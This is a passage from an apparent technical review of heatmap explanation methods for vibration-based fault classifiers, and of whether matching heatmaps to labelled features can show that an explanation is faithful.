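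A network can therefore recognise a clipped signal by the new lines at higher orders or by the weaker fundamental, and Mey and Neufeld mention both. The fundamental is easy to overlook because both classes have one. Which feature looks most relevant depends partly on the scale of the spectrum. On a linear scale, the fundamental changes more than any other line, by 0.19 compared with 0.11 for the third harmonic. On a decibel scale, the fundamental drops by less than 2 dB, while the third harmonic, which is absent from the unclipped signal, changes far more.

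### Two maps of the same signal

Mey and Neufeld computed a spectrum for each short stretch of signal and stacked the spectra in order of rotation speed. The resulting frequency-RPM map shows vibration strength at each frequency and rotation speed, measured in revolutions per minute (RPM). At 1,200 RPM a shaft turns 20 times a second, so its fundamental mode lies at 20 Hz, and at 2,400 RPM it lies at 40 Hz. Vibrations whose frequency rises with rotation speed therefore form sloping lines, while a resonance stays at one frequency and forms a line parallel to the RPM axis.

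An order-RPM map shows the same signal with each frequency divided by the rotation frequency. The fundamental mode sits at order 1 at every speed, and its harmonics form parallel straight lines at orders 2, 3 and so on. The resonances form curves. For example, a 100 Hz resonance lies at order 5 at 1,200 RPM and at order 2.5 at 2,400 RPM. In either kind of map, a person can quickly see whether a bright line in a heatmap belongs to a rotating part or to the frame.

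The choice of map also changes the network's task. As the speed rises, the third harmonic of a chirp moves across many input positions in the frequency map but stays at the same position in the order map. Mey and Neufeld chose resolutions that give both kinds of spectrum roughly the same number of values, so that the comparison does not depend on input size.

They trained four networks of the same design, one for each combination of data set and map. Each network has two convolutional blocks, followed by a dense layer and a softmax output for the two classes. Each block has a convolutional layer with ReLU, batch normalisation (which rescales the values to a common range) and max-pooling. Training ran for 150 passes through the data, with label smoothing to keep Grad-CAM usable. For the sine data, they used 64% of the signals for training, 16% for choosing the best version of the network and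 20% for testing.

Both sine networks classified every test signal correctly. Because the task was also simple, Mey and Neufeld assumed that the networks represented it perfectly, so they attributed any oddity in a heatmap to the explanation method. However, perfect accuracy alone does not show that a network used the intended features.

### How Global LIME swaps bands between classes

Ordinary LIME explains one input at a time, which Mey and Neufeld considered too slow for their large data sets. They also wanted an explanation in terms of frequency or order bands. Their variant, Global LIME, explains a whole class at once:

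1. Take all the spectra of one class and divide the frequency or order axis into bands.
2. Replace a random selection of bands with data from the other class at the same position.
3. Run the network on the altered spectra and record how its predictions change.
4. Repeat with other selections, and use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to find the bands whose replacement matters most.
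5. Do all this for several numbers of bands and of selected features, and average the resulting heatmaps.

Each replacement band looks realistic because it comes from a real sample of the other class. This avoids the unrealistic gaps that zeros create, though a sample that mixes bands from two classes may still be unusual.

The swap also explains why Global LIME gives the constant tones almost no weight. A band that contains only a tone is the same in both classes, so replacing it changes neither the input nor the output, and the band gets a weight near zero. This would happen with almost any network, including an untrained one or one whose scores depended heavily on the strength of the tones. Global LIME's success in leaving out the tones therefore gives little information about the network. The network's behaviour still determines which of the bands that differ between the classes get high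 weights.

Global LIME produces one heatmap for a whole class, so it cannot explain why the system raised a particular alarm. It also blurs features whose frequency changes with motor speed. Over the motor's range of about 630 to 2,330 RPM, the fundamental mode sweeps from 10.5 to 39 Hz and the third harmonic from 31.5 to 116.5 Hz. A band around 35 Hz contains the third harmonic at low speed and the fundamental at high speed, so Global LIME has to give both the same score. Order maps remove this overlap between harmonics, but in them the resonances shift with speed instead.

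In an appendix, Mey and Neufeld compare the swap with four other ways of filling a band: the class's mean value in that band, the mean of all the class's data, and random noise with the range of either. Judging the heatmaps by eye, they found that the swap picked out the important features more consistently. This is to be expected for signals with constant tones, because a mean or noise erases a tone and the network may react to its absence. The appendix also tests two methods related to Grad-CAM and the epsilon rule of LRP, again by eye.

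### The heatmaps for the clipped sines

For the *cut-off* class, Grad-CAM came close to what Mey and Neufeld had hoped for. On both kinds of map, it highlighted the higher orders of the fundamental mode and ignored the constant tones. For the *normal* class, it highlighted broad areas, especially above the tones, where Mey and Neufeld could see nothing specific to that class.

Mey and Neufeld do not explain these areas, but one possible cause is how Grad-CAM combines feature maps. If a filter has a positive bias and responds negatively to vibration, its feature map is high over every empty stretch of the spectrum and zero at strong lines. Such a filter helps to recognise the *normal* class because it is active where a clipped sine would have harmonics. Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map a single weight, so it highlights all the empty stretches together, including those that are empty in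 both classes. This would fit the order map they describe, in which the high orders were bright but the lines of the constant tones were dark.

In the *cut-off* class, LRP-Z highlighted even more of the higher orders than Grad-CAM did, but it also highlighted the constant tones. In the *normal* class, it highlighted the fundamental mode and the tones. Because LRP-Z highlighted all the strong parts of the spectrum, Mey and Neufeld conclude that it mostly reproduced the input with better contrast and added no information about how the network worked. This matches the five-bin example, where LRP-Z multiplied each bin's gradient by its strength.

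The same multiplication prevents LRP-Z from marking an absent feature. The missing third harmonic is evidence for the *normal* class, but an input of zero receives zero relevance, however strongly the network would have responded to a vibration at that frequency. For the *normal* class, LRP-Z could at best mark the stronger fundamental.

The way the heatmaps were plotted might also explain why the tones showed up. In their July 2022 preprint, Mey and Neufeld plotted LRP-Z on a logarithmic colour scale, which brightens weak values, and named this scale as one possible reason. The published version uses a linear scale for every method and the tones are still there, so the colour scale cannot be the whole explanation. Other display choices might still contribute, since the published heatmaps show only positive values for Grad-CAM and LRP-Z and crop the extreme values for every method. Mey and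 Neufeld warn that such scaling affects how well people can interpret the results.

Global LIME highlighted the same region for both classes, a broad band just above the fundamental mode, where the harmonics of the clipped sine lie. It left out the constant tones. For the *normal* class, however, Mey and Neufeld had expected the lowest part of the spectrum to be highlighted, because the fundamental is stronger there. In the preprint, they defend the result by arguing that a network with only two classes can classify a signal by whether the higher orders are present, so the same band explains both answers.

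The defence is reasonable, but it also applies to Grad-CAM. If the absence of harmonics counts as a good explanation for the *normal* class, then some of the empty areas that Grad-CAM highlighted may also be correct, namely those where a clipped sine would have had harmonics. On the order map, Mey and Neufeld also count it as correct that Global LIME did not highlight the fundamental. But they had named the fundamental's strength as a mark of the *normal* class, and on a linear scale it is the largest difference between the classes.

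### Counting relevant and irrelevant pixels

The published version adds a numerical comparison, which the preprint lacks. Mey and Neufeld call each point of a map a pixel and define three kinds:

- Relevant pixels are those with the "top 80%" of values after subtracting one class's spectrum from the other's and taking absolute values.
- Irrelevant pixels have a value above 0.1 in the *normal* class and are not relevant.
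- Highlighted pixels are those with the top 80% of intensity in a heatmap.

The true-positive rate is the share of relevant pixels that a method highlighted, and the false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant pixels it highlighted. The study also used the Pearson correlation between the heatmap and the values of the relevant pixels in the input. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the heatmap tends to be dark where those pixel values are high.

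LRP-Z and Global LIME found more of the relevant pixels than Grad-CAM. LRP-Z also had a high false-positive rate, because it highlighted the constant tones, while Grad-CAM and Global LIME had almost no false positives. Taken at face value, these counts favour Global LIME. Grad-CAM's correlation was negative for the *normal* class on both kinds of map.

#### What the false-positive rate leaves out

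Grad-CAM has a low false-positive rate even though its heatmaps show large bright areas that contain no class information. This is possible because a pixel counts as irrelevant only if its value in the *normal* class is above 0.1. The faint and empty parts of the spectrum are therefore neither relevant nor irrelevant, and highlighting them doesn't produce false positives.

A small invented example shows how much this matters. It has ten pixels at one rotation speed. Two are the fundamental and the third harmonic, which differ between the classes, two are constant tones, and six are empty.

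| Invented heatmap highlights | Relevant pixels found | False positives as Mey and Neufeld count them | False positives among all eight other pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental, third harmonic and both tones | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
| Third harmonic and all six empty pixels | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 |

Mey and Neufeld's measure gives the first heatmap a false-positive rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero. Counting every pixel outside the two relevant ones changes the rates to 25% and 75%, reversing the order. The first heatmap resembles the output of LRP-Z and the second that of Grad-CAM for the *normal* class. Global LIME also benefits from the measure, because its broad bands cover the empty space between the harmonics, which the measure does not count.

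There is a case for leaving out the empty pixels, because they greatly outnumber the others and a measure that included them could give a high score to any method that left most of the map dark. Empty pixels can also be informative, as the missing harmonics are in the *normal* class. But an engineer who saw a bright patch where there was no vibration would hardly accept that the heatmap had no false positives.

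The problem does show up in the correlation with the input, which is negative for Grad-CAM. Mey and Neufeld attribute this to the large areas Grad-CAM highlighted at high frequencies and orders. A heatmap that is bright where the spectrum is empty and dark where it is strong will correlate negatively with the input. Grad-CAM scores worst on this measure, although its false-positive rate is among the best.

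#### What counts as the top 80%

The counts also depend on the "top 80%" threshold, which is ambiguous. It could mean the top 80% of pixels by number, so that four-fifths of every map would count as relevant, though most of that area would be empty. It could also mean all pixels with values above a cut-off set relative to the largest value.

For the ideal clipped sine on a linear scale, the largest difference between the classes is 0.19, at the fundamental. If pixels count as relevant when they exceed 20% of that maximum, the limit is 0.04, so the fundamental and the third harmonic pass but the fifth harmonic, at 0.02, does not. If the limit is 80% of the maximum, or 0.15, only the fundamental passes, and a method that marked every harmonic except the fundamental would find none of the relevant pixels. Real maps have broader lines than this calculation assumes, and rescaling would shift the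 limits. Still, the choice of limit, which is independent of the explanation method, can greatly change the method's true-positive rate.

The study defines relevant pixels as those where the two classes differ, and Global LIME works by exchanging one class for the other. The test therefore measures agreement with a standard that is closer to Global LIME's procedure than to that of LRP-Z, which compares the input with zero.

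### The motor with weights on its shaft

The real recordings come from a test rig that Mey, Neudeck and colleagues (2020) describe in *Machine Learning-Based Unbalance Detection of a Rotating Shaft Using Vibration Data*. An electric motor drives a shaft that carries a small 3D-printed nylon disc with recesses for weights. The team recorded the empty disc and four strengths of imbalance with three vibration sensors that took 4,096 readings a second. A weight of mass m at distance r from the axis pulls on the shaft with a force of m × r × ω², where ω is the rotation speed. This force grows nearly fourteenfold between about 630 and 2,330 RPM, so the same weight is much harder to detect at low speed.

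For every strength of imbalance, the team made one recording for training and another for testing, and took the weights apart and remounted them in between. A network that had memorised the details of one assembly would therefore do badly on the test. This makes the test more demanding than those in the bearing studies that Vieira and colleagues criticise, although all the recordings come from one rig with one motor.

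The best model that Mey and colleagues tried in 2020 was a network of dense layers that took scaled spectra as input and classified 98.6% of one-second windows correctly. Their best CNN, which worked on the raw waveform, reached 94.0%. About four-fifths of the test windows came from unbalanced runs, so always predicting "unbalanced" would have scored about 80%.

Mey and Neufeld's CNNs reached 99.66% accuracy with frequency spectra and 98.49% with order spectra. They describe both results as improvements on an earlier best of 98.2%, but only the frequency result exceeds the 98.6% in the 2020 preprint. The order network's error rate was 1.51%, more than four times the frequency network's 0.34%.

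#### A different picture on each map

These recordings have no exact list of relevant pixels, so the standard is the engineer's expectation that imbalance appears mainly at the rotation frequency (order 1). How well a method met that expectation depended on the map.

| Method | Frequency-RPM map | Order-RPM map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | For imbalance, the rotation frequency and many of its orders; little emphasis on resonances | Low contrast, with some emphasis on the orders |
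| LRP-Z | Mostly resonances, and nearly the same for both classes | For imbalance, clear emphasis on orders 1 and 2, but no part of the input marked as irrelevant |
| Global LIME | The range below 500 Hz and the top of the range near 2,000 Hz; weaker bands near 800, 1,200 and 1,600 Hz | Mostly orders below 10, with further bands at 14, 17 and about 24 |

On the order maps, LRP-Z showed imbalance more clearly than Grad-CAM did. Mey and Neufeld call this a significant improvement for LRP-Z and describe Grad-CAM's heatmaps as less informative than they were on the frequency maps. An engineer who had seen only the frequency maps would probably choose Grad-CAM and reject LRP-Z.

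The study does not explain the reversal, and its design does not isolate the cause, because changing the map also means training a new network, which may have learned to use different features. The position of the fundamental mode probably contributes. On the order map, the mode stays at the same input position at every speed, so the network can give that position a large weight, and LRP-Z then multiplies the large gradient by a strong vibration. On the frequency map, the mode moves with speed, so the network has to spread its weights over the whole sweep, while the resonances stay in place.

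The two maps also contain different information. The order map stops at order 25, which is about 970 Hz at the top speed of 2,330 RPM. It therefore excludes the region near 2,000 Hz that both Grad-CAM and Global LIME highlighted on the frequency map. The order network could not have used that region, which may be one reason for its lower accuracy.

Imbalance would not be expected to show up near 2,000 Hz in a motor that turns at most 39 times a second. The network may have found a real side effect of the added weight, such as a change in how the bearing rattles, or an accidental difference between the recordings. An accident of assembly is less likely, because the network kept its accuracy after the team remounted the weights. Both methods may also be wrong about the region. Their agreement on an unexpected feature gives a developer a reason to investigate, but Mey and Neufeld did not test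 how accurate the network is without that feature.

They were more concerned that all three methods marked a large share of the spectrum as relevant, although imbalance usually produces one very strong signal at the rotation frequency. They propose that future methods reserve high scores for features whose removal lowers the accuracy.

### What the authors concluded, and what a survey reported

Mey and Neufeld judged the methods by whether a heatmap highlights the features that distinguish the classes, leaves out those that do not, and explains the individual recording. Each method met these conditions only in part. Grad-CAM left out the constant tones but highlighted areas without class information. LRP-Z highlighted the harmonics but also the tones. Global LIME best separated the harmonics from the tones, but its resolution was coarse and it did not explain single recordings. Mey and Neufeld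 do not name a best method, but they regard the results of Grad-CAM and LRP-Z as complementary and suggest combining them.

Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) later gave a less balanced account of the vibration study in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, their review of 102 articles on explainable and interpretable models for machine maintenance. In their short summary, LRP highlighted features that do not distinguish the classes, LIME highlighted unimportant features, and Grad-CAM highlighted the important ones. They present the study, along with the comparison by Solís-Martín and colleagues, as validation of Grad-CAM.

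The survey's criticism of LRP matches the results for the sine data, but its criticism of LIME does not. On those data, Global LIME found more relevant pixels than Grad-CAM, with almost no false positives, and Mey and Neufeld faulted Grad-CAM for highlighting areas without class information. The survey's criticism of LIME may refer to the motor recordings, where Global LIME marked several bands that have no obvious connection with imbalance. But Grad-CAM also highlighted the region near 2,000 Hz in those recordings, and it lost much of its contrast on the order map.

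Cummins and colleagues cautiously conclude from the study that methods built for a particular type of model may outperform methods that work with any model. This conclusion depends on their classing LRP, like LIME, as model-agnostic, which leaves Grad-CAM as the only model-specific method. But LRP needs a network's weights and intermediate values, and Mey and Neufeld class it with Grad-CAM as specific to neural networks. Under that grouping, one model-specific method had many false positives, the other had few, and LIME, the only model-agnostic method, did at least as well as both on the pixel counts. These results therefore don't show a general advantage for either group.

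The survey's description of the experiment also needs two corrections:

- **Where the labels came from.** Cummins and colleagues write that Mey and Neufeld labelled the important features before training the CNN. This could suggest that engineers marked up recordings by hand. In fact the relevant features of the sine data followed from the clipping, and a subtraction of the two classes located them. The motor recordings had labels for the state of the machine but none for individual features.
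- **What the networks did.** The survey describes the task as anomaly detection. It defines that term as deciding whether a fault has occurred, which makes it a two-class problem, and on that definition the description is correct. But all four networks learned from labelled examples of both classes, so they were fault classifiers.

The second point matters for applying the results to anomaly detectors. Mey and Neufeld mention an earlier use of Grad-CAM for anomaly detection in a rotating machine, but leave open whether their results apply to anomaly detectors more generally. Global LIME in particular would need changes, because it takes its replacement bands from the opposite class and a detector trained only on normal data has no second class. One could swap normal bands into a suspicious recording and measure the drop in anomaly score, but there would be no anomalous bands to swap into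 a normal recording.

Tang and colleagues describe class activation methods, the family that includes Grad-CAM, as the mainstream choice for explaining fault-diagnosis networks, so Grad-CAM's reputation has practical consequences. An independent check of the vibration study would take little effort, because Mey and Neufeld published their code, including the script that generates the clipped sines, and the motor recordings are public. No other team appears to have repeated the comparison or used the sine data to test further methods. The published results therefore rest on four trained networks, one for each combination of data set and map, with no measure of how much the heatmaps would vary if the networks were retrained.

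## What agreement with labelled features can prove

When Mey and Neufeld compared heatmaps with the known difference between two kinds of signal, a good match normally required both that the network used the labelled features and that the explanation method correctly reported what the network used. If the heatmap for an unbalanced motor is dark at the rotation frequency, the network may have learned something else or the method may have failed, and the comparison alone cannot show which. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, call this an entanglement of the model with the explanation method.

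Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed how much a label score can change when only the model changes. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, which can be explained exactly because each pixel contributes its brightness times its weight. They drew a box around each digit and measured the share of heatmaps in which the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside the box. They then changed the top left pixel's weights until that pixel had the largest contribution for every class. This raised all the class scores by the same amount, so the accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share fell from 100% to 0%.

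The heatmap described the class score exactly both before and after the change, yet its agreement with the labels collapsed. This holds even if one objects that a heatmap of the decision should leave out the corner pixel, because that pixel never affects which digit the network predicts. Lerma and Lucas made a similar point about competing classes.

### A match in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change an engineer's belief that the method is faithful. Suppose the engineer starts with a probability of 0.7 and, for simplicity, treats faithfulness as yes-or-no. All the numbers here are assumptions.

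| Explanation method | Does the network use the labelled feature? | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | 0.95 |
| Faithful | No | 0.05 |
| Unfaithful | Yes or no | 0.4 |

The 0.4 allows for methods that mostly reproduce strong vibrations, since engineers often label strong vibrations too.

Suppose the network uses the labelled feature with probability 0.9, whether or not the method is faithful. A faithful method then produces a match with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and

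P(faithful | match) = (0.7 × 0.86) / (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.602 / 0.722 ≈ 0.83

If the engineer is less sure of the network and puts that probability at 0.5, a faithful method matches only half the time. The result is 0.35 / 0.47, or about 0.74, only slightly above the engineer's initial 0.7. The same calculation gives the other values below.

| Network uses the feature (before the test) | Method faithful, after a match | Method faithful, after a mismatch | Network uses the feature, after a match |
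|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

In the row for 0.5, the match raises confidence that the network uses the labelled feature from 0.5 to 0.84 but barely changes confidence in the method. In the last row, the match lowers confidence in the method, because a faithful heatmap would probably have shown something other than the labelled feature. With these numbers, a match lowers confidence in the method when the initial probability that the network uses the feature is below about 0.39.

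Even if the engineer were certain that the network relies on the labelled feature, a match would raise the probability that the method is faithful only to 0.85, because unfaithful methods match so often. If they matched only 10% of the time, the probability would rise from 0.83 to 0.95 without that certainty. If they matched 86% of the time, as often as faithful methods do, a match would tell the engineer nothing about the method. Testing more recordings does not solve this, since a network that relies on an unexpected cue may do so in every recording, and a method that copies strong inputs will do so every time.

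### The dispute over human labels

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human labels from tests of faithfulness because these labels reflect what people think the model should do. They also say an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. If a loose sensor makes a network report imbalance in a healthy motor, a faithful heatmap should mark the parts of the signal affected by the loose sensor. That heatmap would fail a test against a label at the rotation frequency. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject expert judgement of a heatmap's faithfulness, because an expert who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

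Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing an explanation method to a telescope. Astronomers judge a telescope by how well it shows what is in the sky, regardless of what they expected to find. An explanation method should likewise be judged by how well it shows the model's decision process, which may differ from human reasoning. Yet agreement with human expectations was the most common of twelve criteria in the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Jin and colleagues count 68 papers that used it, out of 181 with a quantitative evaluation.

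They worry mainly that developers will choose a method by its plausibility. With the model fixed, a more plausible method makes wrong predictions look better along with right ones. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, they had found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. They also prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person who relies on it cannot do better with the model than the more accurate of the two alone, because their combined accuracy is a weighted average. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and an engineer 80%. If the engineer accepts 70% of the detector's decisions, with no tendency to accept the right ones, the combined accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%.

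This argument concerns the usefulness of explanations, and for most of it Jin and colleagues assume that the explanations are already reasonably faithful. They argue separately that plausibility cannot measure faithfulness. In their causal diagram, the model and the explanation method together determine the heatmap. Plausibility is measured by comparing the heatmap with human labels, and faithfulness by comparing it with the model. They argue that once the heatmap is known, the plausibility score adds no information about its faithfulness.

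In fault detection, labelled features are usually evidence about the model, because the physics behind the labels also affects what a network may learn. For example, the physics that leads engineers to label the rotation frequency for imbalance also makes it a feature that a trained network may use. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other ways there are to solve the task.

Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, studied this problem for graph neural networks, which take networks of linked points, such as the atoms of a molecule, as input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists the pitfalls they found:

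- A network may learn to detect only one class and treat the other as the default, through its bias terms. It then never uses the feature that researchers labelled for the default class.
- The input may contain more evidence than the network needs, so that a faithful explanation finds only part of what the researchers labelled.
- A trivial rule that ignores the network, such as choosing a point's nearest neighbours, may agree with the labels.
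- The network may be poorly trained, or its design may force it to process parts of the input outside the labels.

Despite their paper's title, Faber and colleagues still relied on known answers and built three artificial datasets intended to avoid these pitfalls. They object to labels that researchers have not checked against what a network could learn. The objection applies equally to artificial data and data labelled by hand.

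### When one of several cues is enough

Pictures of zebras and salmon differ in both the animals' anatomy and their surroundings. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* to show that a correct answer does not reveal which difference a network learned. Because either difference is enough to tell the animals apart, a network can be perfectly accurate while ignoring the one that researchers labelled.

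A labelled feature can also contain redundant parts. In a common test for graph networks, the labelled reason for a classification is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. An explanation that marks only the triangle may therefore be complete even though it misses part of the label. The paper recommends using the smallest pattern that is enough for the particular network as the label. This is sensible, but the label then depends on the trained model.

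Harmonics pose the same problem. Suppose researchers label the fundamental and the third, fifth and seventh harmonics of a clipped sine, and the network detects only the third, the strongest harmonic that clipping adds. A faithful heatmap marks one of the four labelled features, a true-positive rate of 25%, while a heatmap that reproduces the spectrum can mark all four. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) warns of this effect for graph networks, noting that a method can look weak when it is compared with only one of several correct explanations.

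*XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) reports such a second cue in three of four artificial datasets that researchers use to test explanation methods. In one of them, the task is to detect whether a random graph has a 3 × 3 grid attached, and the labels mark the grid. But the grid also raises the average number of links per point. That average was at most 1.93 in graphs without a grid and at least 2.20 in graphs with one, so a network could classify every graph from the average alone.

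The researchers trained three kinds of network on these data, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then scored heatmaps from class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the labels and random heatmaps score about 0.5. The heatmaps for one network scored 1.0 against the grid labels and 0.731 against new labels that marked the points with the most links. For another network, the scores were 0.806 and 1.0. The same explanation method could therefore score perfectly or much lower, depending on which labels the researchers used.

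Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the two networks had learned different rules. This is probably true, but the argument is partly circular because they inferred the rules from heatmaps whose faithfulness was uncertain. For the third network, the two explanation methods they relied on gave opposite results. CAM agreed better with the grid labels (0.954 against 0.822), while integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, agreed better with the new labels (1.0 against 0.863). They attribute such differences to the use of gradients on inputs that carry no information. The existence of the second cue can be established without heatmaps, by counting links.

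### Features that help without indicating the class

Redundancy leads a faithful heatmap to leave out labelled features. The opposite can happen too, when the network needs something that the labels omit. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. The class z is either 1 or −1, and there are two measurements:

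x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here η is noise. For example, x₁ could be the reading from a motor sensor that also picks up a nearby pump, and x₂ the reading from a sensor that picks up only the pump. If the motor is faulty (z = 1) and the pump is silent (η = 0), x₁ is 1. If the motor is healthy (z = −1) and the pump is loud (η = 3), x₁ is 2, so the motor sensor gives a higher reading for the healthy motor. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives 1 in the faulty case and −1 in the healthy one, so a network with weights (1, −1) classifies every case correctly.

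The pump is just as loud beside healthy motors as beside faulty ones, so x₂ alone doesn't indicate the class. Wilming and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable. It helps by removing noise from another feature. An engineer asked where the fault shows up would label only x₁, as would a researcher labelling every feature that differs between the classes. But for a faulty motor beside the loud pump, LRP-Z assigns x₁ a relevance of 4 and x₂ a relevance of −3. These values correctly describe how the network reached its score of 1.

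In a more general version, each measurement has its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c between them. The best possible classifier then has weights in the ratio

w₁ : w₂ = 1 : −c × s₁/s₂

For c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, which Wilming and colleagues use, the ratio is 1 : −1.01, so the uninformative feature gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Ignoring it and using only x₁ would lower the best possible accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%.

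Wilming and colleagues worked out the explanations that a range of methods give for this classifier. The gradient equals the weights and LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to them, so both assign importance to x₂. For LRP and its generalisation, deep Taylor decomposition, the result depends on the reference point, and x₂ receives no importance if the reference is the noise itself. Several methods that use the statistics of the training data also give x₂ an importance of exactly zero.

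Wilming and colleagues count credit for x₂ as an error, because they define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the class. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, the credit is correct, because the classifier uses x₂ and a heatmap that gives it zero misdescribes the computation. Wilming and colleagues have a practical reason for their definition, which is that people tend to assume a highlighted feature is associated with the outcome. A faithful heatmap can therefore mislead an engineer who uses it to locate damage. If it highlights the pump's vibration, for example, the engineer may look for a fault in the pump.

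Their example shows that labels based on differences between classes can omit features that an accurate model needs. The example is linear and has only two features, so it does not show how often suppressors occur in trained CNNs.

### Data with one usable cue

These objections are much weaker when researchers build the data so that only one cue can solve the task. Suppose exactly one feature differs between two equally common classes and the rest of the input has the same distribution in both. A network that ignored that feature would be right half the time, so a network that is right every time on new data must use it. The labels therefore mark a feature the network is known to use, and they don't depend on human opinion about how it ought to reason.

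This answers much of Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, because their rule concerns labels that reflect human expectations, whereas the label here records where the information is. A method that does not highlight the only usable cue has failed. In the numerical example, the probability that the network uses the feature becomes 1, and a mismatch then lowers confidence in the method from 0.7 to 0.16.

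DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, draws the same distinction in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. Comparing a heatmap with the labels can measure fidelity (faithfulness) if the way the data were made allows only one rationale, but it measures plausibility if the labels come from human judgement. According to the catalogue, both comparisons assume that an accurate model uses the intended rationale, and artificial data do not always have only one rationale.

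Some evidence suggests that agreement with labels can indicate faithfulness in practice. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared two kinds of score on three graph datasets with labels. One measured agreement with the labels, and the other measured, without using the labels, whether the model's prediction changed when the highlighted parts were removed and stayed the same when only those parts were kept. The two scores were strongly correlated, as one would expect if the networks had mostly learned the intended patterns, but a correlation on three datasets does not guarantee one on others.

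The argument from a single cue needs several conditions:

- Nothing outside the labelled features differs between the classes, either alone or in combination.
- Nothing outside them helps the network to interpret them, as a suppressor would.
- The network needs every labelled part, so that a faithful heatmap has no reason to leave any of them dark.
- The network is accurate on new data, and the prediction under explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's point about wrong predictions still stands, and DFKI passes on a recommendation to compare only correct and sufficiently confident ones.
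- The class under explanation has evidence of its own and is not merely the default.
- A rule that ignores the network agrees poorly with the labels. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that on some existing datasets even randomly chosen points or links can recover them.

Even when the data meet all of these conditions, high accuracy proves only that the network uses the cue, not that it ignores everything else. A network could add a small contribution from an irrelevant feature to a large one from the cue and still classify every input correctly. A faithful heatmap would then mark both.

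### The clipped sines under these conditions

Mey and Neufeld's artificial signals meet some of the conditions well. Because both sine networks were perfectly accurate, each must have used something that differs between the classes. The constant tones also serve as decoys, since a method that merely copies strong vibrations will mark them along with the fundamental and so be easier to detect.

Global LIME weakens this protection, because its swaps leave the tones dark for almost any network. Suppose an unfaithful version of Global LIME therefore has a 0.9 chance of matching the labels, up from 0.4. A match would then raise confidence in the method only from 0.70 to 0.71, even if we were certain about the network.

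Clipping weakens the fundamental (from 1 to about 0.81) and adds harmonics. We cannot tell from perfect accuracy which of these changes a network used, so a heatmap that marks only one of them might be entirely faithful. The network may also have no evidence specific to the *normal* class, because it can detect harmonics and call everything else normal. Results for the *cut-off* class are therefore the better test of the methods.

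#### Could the tones serve as a reference level?

Mey and Neufeld treated the tones as irrelevant because they are the same in both classes, but a suppressor variable is also the same in both classes. Suppose the recording level varied by up to 25% in either direction after the clipping. The fundamental would range from 0.75 to 1.25 in normal signals and from 0.61 to 1.01 in clipped ones, so its strength alone could not always separate them. A constant tone of strength 0.5 would vary with the recording level in the same proportion, so dividing the fundamental by the tone would give 2 for every normal signal and 1.62 for every clipped one. The tone alone would not indicate the class, but a network that used the fundamental would need the tone to correct for the recording level.

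If the signals have a fixed level, a network can classify them without using the tones, but it may still use them. One network might classify a signal as normal when the fundamental exceeds 0.9, and another when the fundamental exceeds 1.8 times the tone. If the tone is always 0.5, both rules classify every signal the same way and are equally accurate. A faithful heatmap would mark the tone for the second network but not for the first. Perfect accuracy on the sine data therefore cannot show that the tones LRP-Z highlighted were false positives for faithfulness, meaning features the network did not use.

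The published heatmaps give a reason to doubt that the tones acted as a reference. In the simplest version of such a rule, a stronger tone counts for *cut-off* and against *normal*. But LRP-Z's heatmaps, which showed only positive values, marked the tones for both classes. More likely, the tones raised both class scores, as Wang and Wang's corner pixel did. If the increases were equal, they would cancel out in the decision, and the heatmaps would be faithful to each score without helping an engineer with the choice between the classes.

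Three changes to the signals would make the test more conclusive. Dividing the clipped chirp by 0.81 would give the fundamental the same amplitude in both classes and raise the third harmonic to about 0.13. Filtering out the higher harmonics would leave the third as the only difference between the classes. Varying the strength of the tones at random, independently of the class and the chirp, would make them an unreliable reference, so a network that relied heavily on them would make mistakes. The signals would be less like those of a real machine, but a heatmap that missed the third harmonic in the *cut-off* class would then be clear evidence against the method.

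## Real faults and anomalies compared with expert knowledge

Mey and Neufeld trusted their sine networks and attributed any oddity in a heatmap to the explanation method. In several studies of real defects, researchers instead trust the explanation method. When a heatmap is dark where an expert found the defect, they conclude that the detector raised the alarm for the wrong reason. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the detector or the explanation method is at fault, so this conclusion is only as reliable as the explanation method. Most of these studies also concern anomaly detectors, for which Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME all need changes.

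### Explaining an anomaly score

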